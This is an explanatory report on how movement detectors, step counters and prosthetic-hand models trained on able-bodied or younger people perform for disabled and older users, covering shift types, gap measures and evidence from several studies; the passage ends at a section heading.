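# Population shift in medical and wearable machine learning: how models trained on able-bodied or majority-group data perform for everyone else

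## What is population shift, and how is a performance gap measured?

Population shift is a mismatch between the people who supplied a model's training data (the source group) and the people who later depend on the model (the target group). For example, software can use a phone's motion sensor to recognise whether its owner is walking, standing or sitting. Albert, Toledo and colleagues found in *Using Mobile Phones for Activity Recognition in Parkinson's Patients* (2012) that such software, when trained on healthy adults, may mistake the irregular gait of a person with Parkinson's disease for standing or sitting.

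The same issue arises with watches that measure pulse by shining light into the skin, prosthetic hands that respond to muscle signals, and software that reads X-rays or scores a patient's risk. The source group is often able-bodied, meaning without the impairment in question, or mostly young, light-skinned or wealthy. A performance gap is the difference in a stated measure of accuracy between two groups that use the same model. Testing whether a gap exists requires a different test from testing whether population shift caused it.

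Models are trained on examples with known answers. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) uses a public data set in which thirty people carried a phone while they sat, stood, lay down, walked and climbed up and down stairs. Each example contains 2.56 seconds of movement, summarized as 561 numbers called features, and the name of the activity. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings until its outputs match those names as closely as possible. To test the model, developers hold back some examples from training and count the model's errors on them. If the held-back examples come from the source group, the resulting error rate is an estimate only for similar people.

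### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the input, such as a motion trace or a scan, and Y for the right answer.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each answer given an input, P(Y given X), stays the same. For example, if a step counter developed on students is used by people in their eighties, more of its inputs will be slow, short steps, but these should still be counted as steps. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the medical example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones.

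Prevalence shift means that the condition or activity is more or less common in the target group than in the training data. Falls, for example, are rare among office workers but much more common in a care home. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a disease classifier trained on data from a period with few cases and then used during an outbreak.

Concept shift occurs when the same input implies a different answer in different populations. A rhythmic wrist movement might mean walking in one person and a resting tremor in another. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) examines this problem in predicting whether a cancer will return. Two patients with identical records can face different risks because their hospitals differ in standards of care, or because an unrecorded genetic change is more common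 in one patient's population than in the other's.

The type of shift affects which remedies can help. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that under pure covariate shift, the best possible model for the whole population is also the best for each group, so adding group membership as an input has no benefit. Adding it can help under the other kinds of shift. Under concept shift, more data from the source group will not help, because for some inputs those data contain the wrong answer for the target group.

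The categories are not strictly separate. A change in prevalence alone changes how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose a test detects 90 percent of cases and 90 percent of healthy people test negative. The share of its alarms that are correct falls from half when one person in ten has the disease to about one in twelve when one in a hundred has it. Pfohl and colleagues also define a "presentation shift", in which a condition is equally common in both groups but looks different in the data. The Parkinson's gait fits that description best, since the activity is still walking and only the signal has changed. Butler and colleagues consider mixtures of shifts more common than not in healthcare. They add that the statistical labels don't explain why the data differ, which matters for choosing a remedy.

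### Why a small group barely moves the average

Standard training minimises average loss, where loss is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the right answer. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, write this average as the sum of the individual losses divided by the number of examples. Sort the same examples by group g and the average becomes

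R = sum over groups of (share of g) × (R of g)

where R of g is the average loss within that group. Accuracy averages in the same way. Suppose that 95 percent of users get 96 percent accuracy and the remaining 5 percent get 60 percent. The overall figure is 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 60 = 94.2 percent, which looks like a good product. Bringing the small group all the way up to 96 would add 1.8 points. A developer could gain the same 1.8 points by nudging the large group from 96 to about 97.9. One point for the large group weighs as much as nineteen for the small one, and a group that is absent from the training data has a share of zero, so its errors do not enter the sum at all.

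This does not make a gap inevitable, because minimising the average serves both groups if a single model can fit both. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten tasks with real-world shifts, includes several where a model trained on a mixture of two kinds of data did well on both. Each group's weight in the average matters when the model must lose accuracy for one group to gain it for another.

### Measures of accuracy

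Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is hard to compare across groups because it depends on prevalence, the share of people who have the condition. It combines sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the model clears. If a model has 70 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity in two groups, its accuracy is 92.5 percent in a group with 10 percent prevalence and 85 percent in a group with 40 percent prevalence. The 7.5-point gap comes entirely from prevalence. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) classes accuracy as dependent on prevalence, and sensitivity, specificity and AUC as independent of it. That independence holds only while the condition looks the same in both groups. For example, sensitivity can change too if one group reaches the clinic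 at a later stage of disease.

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. It depends only on the order of the scores. If a model gives every member of one group a risk score 0.2 too low, the order within the group stays the same, and so does the group's AUC. But fewer of its sick members reach a fixed threshold of 0.5, so sensitivity falls, and an auditor who looked only at AUC would miss the drop.

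For tasks with several classes, such as activity recognition, researchers often use macro-F1. For stair climbing, precision is the share of the model's "stairs" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of actual stair climbing that the model labels as "stairs". F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all classes. A tracker that labels four activities correctly but never recognises a fifth, which fills 2 percent of the day, has 98 percent accuracy and a macro-F1 close to 0.8. A gap confined to a rare activity can therefore be large in macro-F1 but invisible in accuracy. However, F1 also depends on how common the activity is, as *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for subgroup analysis, points out.

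Probability calibration is how closely a model's predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. Of the people given a 20 percent risk, about 20 in 100 should go on to have the outcome. Butler and colleagues warn that a model developed on hospital patients may be miscalibrated in general practice, where people come earlier in the course of a disease, though it could still rank patients well. In *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) explain that the usual measure of calibration error gives worse values as the test sample shrinks, so a model can look badly calibrated for a minority group merely because the group is small.

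A model usually cannot perform equally across groups on every measure, even in principle. Pfohl and colleagues show that when prevalence differs between groups, a model that predicts as well as the data allow for each group will be calibrated in all of them, but its sensitivity and specificity will generally differ between them. An unequal score therefore does not prove that the model was trained badly.

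### Difficulty and transfer

A lower score in the target group has two possible sources. The model may have learned from the wrong people, or the task may be harder in that group whoever supplies the data. Write "A to B" for "trained on A, tested on B", with A the source group and B the target group. Then:

- total gap = (A to A) − (A to B)
- difficulty gap = (A to A) − (B to B)
- transfer gap = (B to B) − (A to B)

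The difficulty gap and the transfer gap add up to the total gap because the B to B term cancels. Calderon, Porat and colleagues worked out this split for language models, under other names, in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023). The first two rows below show their thought experiment, in which one model loses 15 points on each of two targets. The last row applies the arithmetic to the phone study.

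| Case | A to A | A to B | B to B | Total gap | Difficulty gap | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented target 1 | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Invented target 2 | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| Albert and colleagues, healthy adults to Parkinson's patients | 86.0 | 60.3 | 75.1 | 25.7 | 10.9 | 14.8 |

The second invented target has a negative transfer gap, meaning that the model performs better on the target group when trained on the source group's data than when trained on the target group's own. This can happen when the source data are more plentiful or cleaner. Replacing them with target data would then reduce performance, even though the total gap is the same as in the first row.

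Calderon and colleagues ran more than 14,000 such comparisons across 21 models and found that a large total gap often reflected harder test material. Those were text tasks, so the proportions may not carry over to medical and wearable data, but harder material could contribute to gaps there too. Ferrante and Echeveste ask of medical images, "Is it biased or is it just more difficult?", and discuss a model that was trained only on women's images and still did worse on women for some diseases.

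Disadvantaged groups can also have easier cases. People with poor access to care tend to get their scans later, when the disease is more advanced and easier to spot. Ferrante and Echeveste note that this can inflate a model's score in the groups one would worry about. The negative difficulty gap then offsets a transfer gap, so the total gap looks harmless.

Most studies cannot separate the difficulty gap from the transfer gap because they lack the B to B test. That test needs enough labelled data from the target group to train a model, and developers often used the source group because such data was scarce. A fair comparison also needs training sets of similar size. If group B supplies less data, the B to B result is too low, which overstates the difficulty gap and understates the transfer gap by the same amount. *WILDS* does not use the B to B comparison for any of its ten tasks because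 it lacks the data. Where possible, it substitutes a model trained on a mixture of both kinds of data, which requires less data from the target group and still holds the test data fixed. In its main comparison for tumour detection, accuracy is 93.2 percent on the training hospitals and 70.3 percent on a new one. The 22.9-point difference is a total gap that combines difficulty and transfer.

A difficulty gap depends on the sensor, the features and the kind of model used, so a better sensor might shrink it.

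### Testing on new people

All of these figures are valid only if nobody appears in both the training and the test data. This is easy to get wrong with wearables because one volunteer contributes hundreds of short recordings, and a random split puts some of them in each set. Leave-one-subject-out testing prevents this. With twenty volunteers, developers train on nineteen, test on the twentieth, repeat until everyone has been the test person, and average the results.

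Saeb and colleagues use four imaginary people to explain the danger of splitting recordings at random. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second; two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here, and a model tested on a new person is right about half the time. If each person has ten recordings and these are split at random between training and testing, the model is right every time, because it can recognise each person by their speed without detecting the disease. It labels 0.4 metres per second as healthy, for example, because a healthy person in the training data walks at that speed.

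The effect is large in real data. On the thirty-person phone data, Saeb and colleagues got an error of 2 percent when they split by recording, even with only two volunteers. When they split by person, the error was 27 percent with two volunteers and 7 to 9 percent with thirty. They also reviewed 62 studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors, 28 of which had split by recording. Among the papers that gave usable figures, the median error was 5.6 percent for those that split by recording and 13 percent for those that split by person.

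This problem is still a risk. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, re-analysed 195 voice recordings from 32 people, some with Parkinson's disease, and changed only how they split the data. Splitting by recording gave an AUC of 0.892, while splitting by person gave 0.693. In a second data set, the model predicted disease severity in new patients no better than guessing the average.

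*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* demonstrates the mechanism directly, using brain recordings from people with and without depression. A classifier that had learned only to tell individuals apart recovered the diagnosis perfectly once the researchers looked up each individual's label. A split without leakage still gave an AUC of 0.939, against 0.9996 for the leaky one, so in that case leakage inflated a signal that was probably real.

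In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), a commentary on the work by Saeb and colleagues, Max Little objects that leave-one-subject-out testing gives unstable estimates when volunteers are few and differ a lot. He adds that it doesn't remove other confounders. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a model can appear to diagnose disease when it is only detecting age. Gaël Varoquaux recommends larger test sets, of 10 to 20 percent of the data, and notes that a model meant to follow one known patient over time should be tested on data split by date instead. These are good reasons to distrust a precise-looking average over eight people, but weaker reasons to let the same person into both the training and test sets when the question is how a model will perform for somebody new.

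Leaving out one able-bodied person at a time still measures only A to A. Leakage can raise the A to A and B to B results, but never the A to B result, because the two groups share no members. A study that splits its data by recording rather than by person will therefore tend to exaggerate both the total gap and the transfer gap.

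## How well do activity and fall detectors trained on able-bodied people work for disabled people?

Movement detectors trained on able-bodied people usually perform worse for disabled people. The drop ranges from almost nothing for detecting falls to about 20 percentage points for recognizing everyday activities after a stroke. Most of the studies behind these figures tested fewer than fifteen disabled people each, so they are better evidence that performance drops than of how much it drops.

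### How a detector turns movement into a label

Phones and watches contain an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a sensor that records acceleration and rotation many times a second. Software cuts this signal into windows, usually 5 to 10 seconds long, and computes features from each. The average acceleration along each axis depends on the device's tilt, which helps to tell lying from standing. The spread of the acceleration reflects how vigorous the movement is, and the signal's strength at each frequency reflects the movement's rhythm. A trained model, or classifier, uses these features to predict the activity. *Activity Recognition for Persons With Stroke Using Mobile Phone Technology* (O'Brien, Shawen and colleagues, 2017) computed 270 features for every 10-second window and kept 151. Many newer detectors use a neural network that learns its own features from the raw signal.

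A healthy adult takes roughly two steps a second, so a 10-second window of walking data from a waist-worn sensor contains about twenty sharp peaks, while a window of standing contains almost none. Healthy volunteers rarely produce feature values in the wide range between the two, so a classifier trained on them to tell walking from standing can place its boundary almost anywhere in that range without making extra errors on the training data. Someone who shuffles at 0.3 metres per second produces fewer and weaker peaks, which the classifier may well label as standing.

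An uneven gait also makes the rhythm less clear, because the peaks in the signal come at irregular intervals. People using a rolling walker keep both hands on its handles, so a watch on the wrist picks up little arm swing. A leg brace alters the signal by changing how the knee bends.

### Parkinson's disease

In an early measurement of this loss of performance, Albert and colleagues (2012) put phones in the front trouser pockets of 18 healthy people and eight people with mild or moderate Parkinson's disease. In a laboratory, everyone walked, stood, sat, stood holding the phone, and left it on a table.

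When the researchers split the recordings by clip, models trained on each group's own data reached 96.1 percent accuracy for healthy people and 92.2 percent for patients. The healthy-trained model reached only 60.3 percent on patients. These figures imply a difficulty gap of 3.9 points between the two groups' own models and a transfer gap of 31.9 points between the two models tested on patients. Splitting by person gives gaps of 10.9 and 14.8 points. Leakage, from having the same person's clips in both the training and test data, more than doubled the apparent transfer gap and reduced the apparent difficulty gap by almost two-thirds.

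Splitting the data by clip had this effect because it raised the patients' own-group score by 17.1 points and the healthy people's by only 10.1. Patients' movements varied more from one person to the next, so having the same patient in the training data helped more. Albert and colleagues also added three rotated copies of each clip, to allow for the different ways a phone can sit in a pocket, and a split by clip could put one copy in the training set and another in the test set.

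The 14.8-point transfer gap is still substantial, and much of it came from errors on walking clips. The model trained on healthy volunteers labelled 60 percent of the patients' walking clips correctly and 30 percent as standing or sitting. A model trained on other patients labelled 83 percent correctly and fewer than 2 percent as standing or sitting, but it recognised only 48 percent of sitting clips, compared with 63 percent for the model trained on healthy volunteers. Age may explain part of the gap, since the patients were around 67 and most of the healthy volunteers were around 25. Albert and colleagues thought this effect was minor, but they had no age-matched group to check.

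### Stroke

O'Brien and colleagues gave waist-worn phones to 30 people who had had a stroke and 15 healthy people, who labelled their own sitting, lying, standing, walking, and climbing up and down stairs. The researchers tested on one left-out person at a time and averaged recall over the six activities. Models trained on healthy people reached 73 percent on healthy people but 53 percent on stroke survivors, while models trained on stroke survivors reached 75 percent on other stroke survivors. The transfer gap is therefore 22 points. The difficulty gap is −2 points, so activities were no harder to recognise after a stroke when the model had learned from other stroke survivors.

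The model trained on healthy people made more errors as impairment became more severe. It misclassified 10 percent of walking and stair climbing as sitting, lying or standing among people who walked faster than 0.8 metres per second, 30 percent among those who walked at 0.4 to 0.8 metres per second, and 51 percent among those who walked more slowly. For the model trained on stroke patients, the corresponding figures were 2, 1 and 7 percent.

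Stroke may not account for all 22 points. The healthy volunteers were 31 on average and the stroke survivors 61. The healthy group was also recorded in daily life over two weeks, whereas the stroke survivors did two of their three sessions in a laboratory. Sitting, lying and standing made up 83 percent of the healthy data but only 54 percent of the stroke data. But these differences do not easily explain why errors rose so steeply with slower walking within the stroke group, since everyone in it followed the same protocol. Training on more healthy volunteers would probably not have helped much. When O'Brien and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the number of people who supplied it, performance on stroke survivors levelled off at about 12 healthy people.

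Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Human Activity Recognition Using a Single Sensor for Stroke Survivors*, found a somewhat smaller transfer gap with different activities. Nine stroke survivors and 14 healthy people walked, brushed their teeth, washed their faces and drank from a cup. With one accelerometer on the forearm, accuracy for stroke survivors was 94.1 percent when the model was trained on stroke survivors and 77.9 percent when it was trained on healthy people. Both figures are probably a little high, because the researchers reported the best of 12 sensor positions and the best number of features.

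Meng and colleagues got their headline accuracy, 95.8 percent, by training and testing on stroke survivors and healthy people together. The result is not evidence that adding healthy people's data helps stroke survivors, because 14 of the 23 people in the test were healthy. The accuracies reported for each level of impairment work out to about 91.7 percent for the stroke survivors alone, slightly below the 94.1 percent from the stroke survivors' own model. With only nine stroke survivors, a difference of that size could be chance.

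They compare their results with an earlier experiment by Luca Lonini and colleagues, who used a waist accelerometer and five activities that included stairs. A model trained on patients reached 54.9 percent, and one trained on healthy people reached 50.3 percent. (Meng and colleagues describe the ten patients as stroke survivors, but O'Brien and colleagues cite the study as one of people with lower-limb impairments.) The two models differed by less than 5 points, but neither was accurate enough to be useful.

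### Braces, walkers and wheelchairs

People with similar impairments can also walk differently because they use different equipment. In *Activity Recognition in Individuals Walking With Assistive Devices* (2017), researchers followed eleven people who needed a brace from thigh to foot, most of them because of polio or a spinal cord injury. Each person switched from a conventional brace to a computer-controlled one. The researchers then tried to recognise five activities in the new brace, using five different sources of training data:

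| Training data | Median accuracy in the new brace (all activities weighted equally) |
|---|---|
| Healthy people of similar age | 53% |
| Other patients in their old braces | 55% |
| Other patients in the new brace | 61% |
| The same patient in the old brace | 66% |
| The same patient in the new brace | 76% |

Data from other patients barely helped unless those patients wore the same brace. The most accurate model had the least training data. The model trained on healthy people recognised only 27 percent of walking and mistook most of the rest for climbing stairs. Mistaking walking for standing, as seen in Parkinson's disease and stroke, is therefore common but not universal.

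Detectors can work well for people with an unusual gait when trained on data from such people. Ahmadi, O'Neil and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning algorithms for activity recognition in ambulant children and adolescents*, studied 22 young people with cerebral palsy, testing each one with models trained on the other 21. Accuracy was between 76 and 89 percent, depending on the algorithm and the sensor's position. The main difficulty was distinguishing comfortable walking from brisk walking. When the researchers merged the two, the models recognised at least 90 percent of walking. The researchers did not test a model trained on children without cerebral palsy, so the study does not show how its accuracy would compare.

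Many activity trackers have no category for wheelchair movement. In *In-lab versus at-home activity recognition in ambulatory subjects*, Albert, Azeze and colleagues (2017) included wheeling among the six activities they studied in 13 people with partial spinal cord injuries. Some participants used joystick-controlled chairs, and in many clips their wheeling was almost indistinguishable from sitting. A waist sensor records very little when someone rolls smoothly forward, regardless of whose data the model was trained on.

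The experiment mainly compared recording locations. Accuracy was 91.6 percent in the laboratory, but 54.6 percent when a laboratory-trained model was tested on recordings from home. A home-trained model reached 85.9 percent. The laboratory-trained model recognised 39 of the 128 wheeling clips from home, and the home-trained model recognised 116. The same people appeared in training and testing throughout, so population shift does not explain the drop. If a study records disabled people in one place and healthy people in another, a difference in accuracy may therefore come from the location rather than the disability.

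O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar drop in six stroke survivors who each had a personal model. Mean recall was 72 percent in the laboratory on another day and 52 percent at home (their abstract gives 77 and 56 percent). Training on home data raised the home figure to 67 percent. When each model was instead trained on the other five people, home data gave no advantage, with recall of 61 percent against 65 percent for laboratory data. Six people are too few to establish whether home recordings are worth collecting for a detector meant for people it wasn't trained on.

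### Step counts

Errors in commercial step counters are harder to explain. *Wearable technology for mobility measurement in orthopedics and traumatology* (2025) notes that most companies do not disclose their algorithms, so outsiders can measure the errors but cannot attribute them to the training data.

*Why your smartwatch may be misleading your doctor* (Özel, Yakşi and colleagues, 2026) compared step counts from an Apple Watch and a waist pedometer with a physiotherapist's count. The 42 participants, aged 51 to 80, each walked for six minutes under four conditions. The watch counted 1.9 percent too many steps when they walked unaided, 9.5 percent too few with a forearm crutch and 36.4 percent too few with a rolling walker. It was almost exactly right when they pushed an oxygen trolley. The waist pedometer stayed within about 5 percent in all four conditions.

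The participants could all walk independently and wore a soft knee sleeve in the assisted walks to mimic a stiff joint. The experiment therefore separates the effect of the equipment from that of a disease. *The Effect of Assistive Devices on the Accuracy of Fitbits* (2025) describes a similar test in healthy people. With a two-wheeled walker, wrist-worn Fitbits were off by 82 to 88 steps on average, while Fitbits on the hip or ankle were off by fewer than three. With a cane, the average error was under four steps at every position.

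Patients who need walking aids have the same problem. In *Accelerometers can correctly count orthopaedic patients' early post-operative steps* (2025), every device did worst with the rolling walker, and even the two best had relative errors of 33 and 42 percent. Wrist devices in the 2025 comparison of orthopaedic patients often recorded no steps for slow walkers. Age and injury made little difference, so slow walking seems to be the main cause.

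Moving the sensor to the waist solves the problem of a still wrist but may not solve the problem of slow walking. In the experiment by Özel and colleagues, the pedometer missed 45 percent of steps on a treadmill at 1.6 kilometres per hour, while the watch missed 16 percent. Sensors in shoe insoles did best in the orthopaedic comparison, especially at low speeds.

### Why fall detection transferred

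*Fall Detection in Individuals With Lower Limb Amputations Using Mobile Phones* (2017) found almost no loss in performance. Ten young adults without amputations and six people with a leg amputation fell forwards, backwards and sideways onto mats or grass, with a phone at the waist, in a pocket or in the hand. They also sat, stood, lay down, walked and climbed stairs. The researchers computed 40 features for each 5-second window and combined four classifiers.

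For people with amputations, the AUC was 0.996 for detectors trained on able-bodied people and 0.995 for those trained on other people with amputations. Sensitivity was 98.9 and 98.4 percent respectively, and specificity was about 97 percent in both cases. The table shows these results with the earlier ones, where A is the healthy or able-bodied group and B is the disabled group.

| Study and measure | A to A | A to B | B to B | Difficulty gap | Transfer gap |
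|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert and colleagues, accuracy, split by clip | 96.1 | 60.3 | 92.2 | 3.9 | 31.9 |
| Albert and colleagues, accuracy, split by person | 86.0 | 60.3 | 75.1 | 10.9 | 14.8 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, mean recall | 73 | 53 | 75 | −2 | 22 |
| Meng and colleagues, accuracy, forearm sensor | 95 | 78 | 94 | 1 | 16 |
| *Fall Detection in Individuals With Lower Limb Amputations Using Mobile Phones*, AUC × 100 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

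A plausible explanation is that the impairment leaves intact the signal that distinguishes a fall. When a body hits the ground, the phone records a large spike in acceleration, however the person was walking beforehand. Ninety-nine percent of the staged falls exceeded twice the acceleration of gravity. The researchers kept only everyday movements that also exceeded this threshold, so the classifier could not succeed just by separating violent movements from gentle ones. Distinguishing walking from standing, however, depends on the vigour and rhythm of the steps, which a stroke or Parkinson's disease reduces.

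The stroke data fit this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues' model, trained on healthy people, mistook less than 1 percent of the stroke survivors' sitting, lying and standing for movement, because a stroke survivor sitting still produces much the same signal as anyone else sitting still. In video analysis of walking, software trained mostly on pictures of able-bodied people often misplaces the joints of a prosthetic leg, particularly after an amputation high on the leg or on both sides. But its estimate of walking speed can still be close to a stopwatch measurement, perhaps because speed depends on the movement of the whole body rather than one ankle.

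An important weakness of the fall result is that all the falls were staged. Both groups followed the same script and fell on the same kind of padding, which may have made their falls look more alike than they would in an accident. The researchers cite earlier work in which detectors developed on simulated falls failed on real ones. The volunteers with amputations were also fit enough to attempt dozens of falls, though two stopped early because of fatigue.

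Three of them then carried the phone through their daily lives for two to seven days, and none of them fell. At a setting that caught 90 percent of the staged falls, the detector raised 1.0, 1.1 and 4.6 false alarms a day. That averages 2.2, compared with 122 for a simple acceleration threshold. But 2.2 a day is still about 800 false alarms a year, for people who may fall only once or twice in that time.

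### Volunteers who imitate an impairment

Recording patients is slow and tiring for them, so some researchers ask able-bodied volunteers to move as if they were impaired. Gabler, Lhoste and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Real-Time Detection of Compensatory Trunk Movements*, wanted to detect when people lean the trunk forward to reach something, such as a cup, because they cannot straighten the elbow. This habit is common after a stroke, and repeating it can hold back the arm's recovery. Ten students performed 38 everyday tasks once freely, once in an elbow brace, and once against a resistance band that pulled the arm towards the opposite shoulder. They wore one IMU on the wrist and one on the chest.

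On students left out of training, the model's macro-F1 was 0.80 and its AUC was between 0.93 and 0.97, depending on the class. When Gabler and colleagues tested it on three stroke patients and one person with a spinal cord injury, macro-F1 fell to 0.43 and the average AUC to 0.78. In one patient, 96 percent of the leans the model reported were real, but it detected only 11 percent of the leaning. In a therapy session with the patient who had a spinal cord injury, it detected 27 percent of the leaning.

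Gabler and colleagues describe the AUC of 0.78 as good discrimination and say the main problem is in measures that depend on a decision threshold. That seems too generous. An AUC of 0.78 means that, given one lean and one non-lean, the model ranks them in the wrong order more than one time in five, compared with about one in twenty among the students. A new threshold would probably recover some of the missed leans, but it would not change the ranking.

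The elbow brace and band reproduce a restricted range of motion but not weakness, spasticity or years of adjustment to them, which may be why the imitation fell short. The drop in performance could also have arisen because a different person labelled the patients' videos and some of the tasks were new. Without a patient-trained model for comparison, nobody can yet tell how much of the drop occurred because patients' movements are harder to classify and how much because the model transferred poorly to patients.

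### Newer networks and tests across diseases

The Parkinson's, stroke and leg-brace studies date from 2012 to 2021 and used features that researchers chose by hand. Newer neural networks have not removed the problem, at least for older people. In *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults*, Khayami, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compared six neural networks on smartwatch data from 14 younger adults and 13 adults aged 61 to 90. They trained separate models on each group's data. Macro-F1 was 76 to 82 percent for the younger group and 34 to 57 percent for the older group. The networks that performed best on younger people were not reliably the best on older people.

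These are 24- to 45-point difficulty gaps in this report's terms, but age is only one possible source. The younger adults performed set activities under supervision, while the older ones went about their lives for a week and spent 87 percent of the recorded time sitting or standing. The networks scored on average 21 points higher on one 62-year-old in the supervised data set than on the older group, although their results for that person rose and fell in a similar pattern. This suggests both age and setting contribute.

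The gap also depended heavily on the features. It shrank from 41 points to 12 when Khayami and colleagues used features from a network already trained on unlabelled wrist recordings from about 100,000 British adults, nearly half of them 65 or older. The younger group's score fell by about 2 points.

Walking speed has been tested across the widest range of diseases. *Continuous Digital Monitoring of Walking Speed in Frail Elderly Patients* (2019) reports that algorithms that work in healthy people overestimate the speed of slow walkers, such as people with multiple sclerosis. Mobilise-D, a research consortium, has since tested algorithms for a single sensor on the lower back. For *Assessing real-world gait with digital technology* (2023), it monitored 108 people for two and a half hours each in daily life. They were healthy older adults and people with Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis,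 a hip fracture, chronic lung disease or heart failure. One algorithm measured stride length best in every group, and one was best in every group at detecting when the foot touches the ground. For detecting walking and counting steps per minute, the best algorithm depended on the group.

Mobilise-D selected and refined its algorithms with patients' data, so the remaining errors probably have more to do with how hard some walks are to measure than with applying the algorithms to a new population. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Reliability of Real-World Digital Mobility Outcomes* (2025) reports that the algorithms are valid across all six groups but less accurate for walks shorter than 10 seconds or slower than 0.5 metres per second. Short walks and slow walks are both typical after a hip fracture, and the average error in speed for that group was 10 percent. In *Mobilise-D insights to estimate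 real-world walking speed in multiple conditions* (2024), five of the 11 people with a hip fracture also used a walking aid, compared with one of the 17 healthy adults.

The 2026 review *Real-world walking speed as a digital biomarker and outcome measure* reports that, for 15 people with Parkinson's disease, the error in measured walking speed was 11 centimetres per second in the laboratory and 17 in daily life, where the algorithm detected only 60 percent of walking. The review also cites a six-year study in which patients slowed by about 2 centimetres per second each year. Averaging over many walks reduces random error, so an error of 17 on one occasion need not hide this trend. The error would matter more if it changed as the person slowed down, and the weaker results below 0.5 metres per second suggest that it might.

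### What disabled people report

In *Sense and Accessibility*, Kane, Guo and Morris (2020) surveyed 40 American adults with physical disabilities about devices that sense movement, touch, speech or identity. Several answers closely match the measured errors. A woman with cerebral palsy wrote that her fitness tracker "doesn't register my steps when I am hanging on to something". Another woman, who walks with a cane, could not use a tracker because she is slow and sometimes shuffles. A motorised wheelchair user had not found a fitness app she could adapt enough to use.

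The survey also covers failures that accuracy studies rarely measure. Fifty-five percent of respondents had encountered technology that did not detect them, such as lights that went out while they were still in the room. A man with spinal muscular atrophy reported that a gaming camera always classified him as squatting. Some of these faults come from a sensor's height or a fixed time limit rather than training data. Kane and colleagues prompted respondents with examples of failure, so the percentages show how many people had ever had a problem, not how often devices fail.

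Respondents coped by asking for help, adapting, avoiding the technology or giving it up. Khayami and colleagues also cite perceived inaccuracy as a main reason older people stop using activity trackers. If a company trains its next model on its customers' recordings, the data will be missing people who stopped using the device.

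## Does able-bodied data help or harm people who use prostheses and exoskeletons?

Data from able-bodied people usually help if the wearer also supplies some labelled recordings. In the closest comparison for prosthetic hands, researchers adapted models to each amputee using three of that person's own examples of each movement. A model first trained on 40 able-bodied people did better than one first trained on ten other amputees, and a model trained on both groups did best. Without the wearer's own examples, all of these models performed close to chance. The evidence on exoskeletons, which are motorised frames that assist the legs, suggests the same but comes from very few patients.

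### How a prosthetic hand reads muscle signals

A contracting muscle produces small voltages, which electrodes on the skin can record as surface EMG (electromyography). Most of the muscles that bend and straighten the fingers lie in the forearm. After an amputation below the elbow, parts of these muscles usually remain and still contract when the person tries to move the missing hand.

Like an activity tracker, the standard software works on short windows of signal, in this case 0.2 to 0.3 seconds long. It computes four features for each electrode: the signal's average size, the total distance it travels up and down, how often it crosses zero and how often its slope reverses. These describe how hard the muscle is working and how rapidly its signal fluctuates. A linear classifier finds the weighted combinations of these features that best separate one movement from another. To train it, the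 user performs each movement several times on cue. Fitting a model to one person with a few labelled recordings is called user calibration, and the user may have to repeat it if the electrodes move.

Amputation makes all of this harder because the limb is shorter, surgeons may have moved or removed muscles, and the remaining muscles often waste away. The person can't see or feel the intended movement, so it is difficult to repeat consistently. The labels are also less certain. *Electromyography data for non-invasive naturally-controlled robotic hand prostheses* (Atzori, Gijsberts and colleagues, 2014) describes recordings of 67 able-bodied people and 11 amputees for NinaPro, a public database of hand movements. The able-bodied volunteers wore a glove that measured their finger movements, but for most of the amputees the only label was the video they were trying to imitate.

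Models are less accurate for amputees even when they learn from the user's own data. With 50 movements, Atzori and colleagues got an average accuracy of 75.3 percent for able-bodied people and 46.3 percent for amputees, a gap of 29 points. With only six movements, Campbell, Chang and colleagues (2020) got 90.5 and 80.6 percent in *A Comparison of Amputee and Able-Bodied Inter-Subject Variability in Myoelectric Control*, a gap of about 10 points. Population shift cannot explain these gaps, because each model was trained and tested on the same person. Age may explain a little, since the amputees in NinaPro were on average about 12 years older than the able-bodied group recorded with the same electrodes.

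Campbell and colleagues also averaged each person's signals over 38 movements and used an algorithm to group people by similarity, without telling it who had an amputation. All ten amputees fell into one group and all 20 able-bodied people into the other. When the algorithm formed six groups, the amputees were spread over four and the able-bodied people over two, which suggests that amputees differ more from one another than able-bodied people do. Eight of the amputees came from a different recording campaign from the able-bodied people, which could have caused some of the separation. But the other two came from the same campaign as the able-bodied people and still grouped with the amputees.

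Most EMG research relies on able-bodied volunteers. In *Intact-to-Amputee Transfer in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding*, Odeyemi and Zhang (2026) report that of the 1,077 studies in their systematic review, 656 (61 percent) studied able-bodied people and 162 (15 percent) studied amputees.

### Forty able-bodied people against ten amputees

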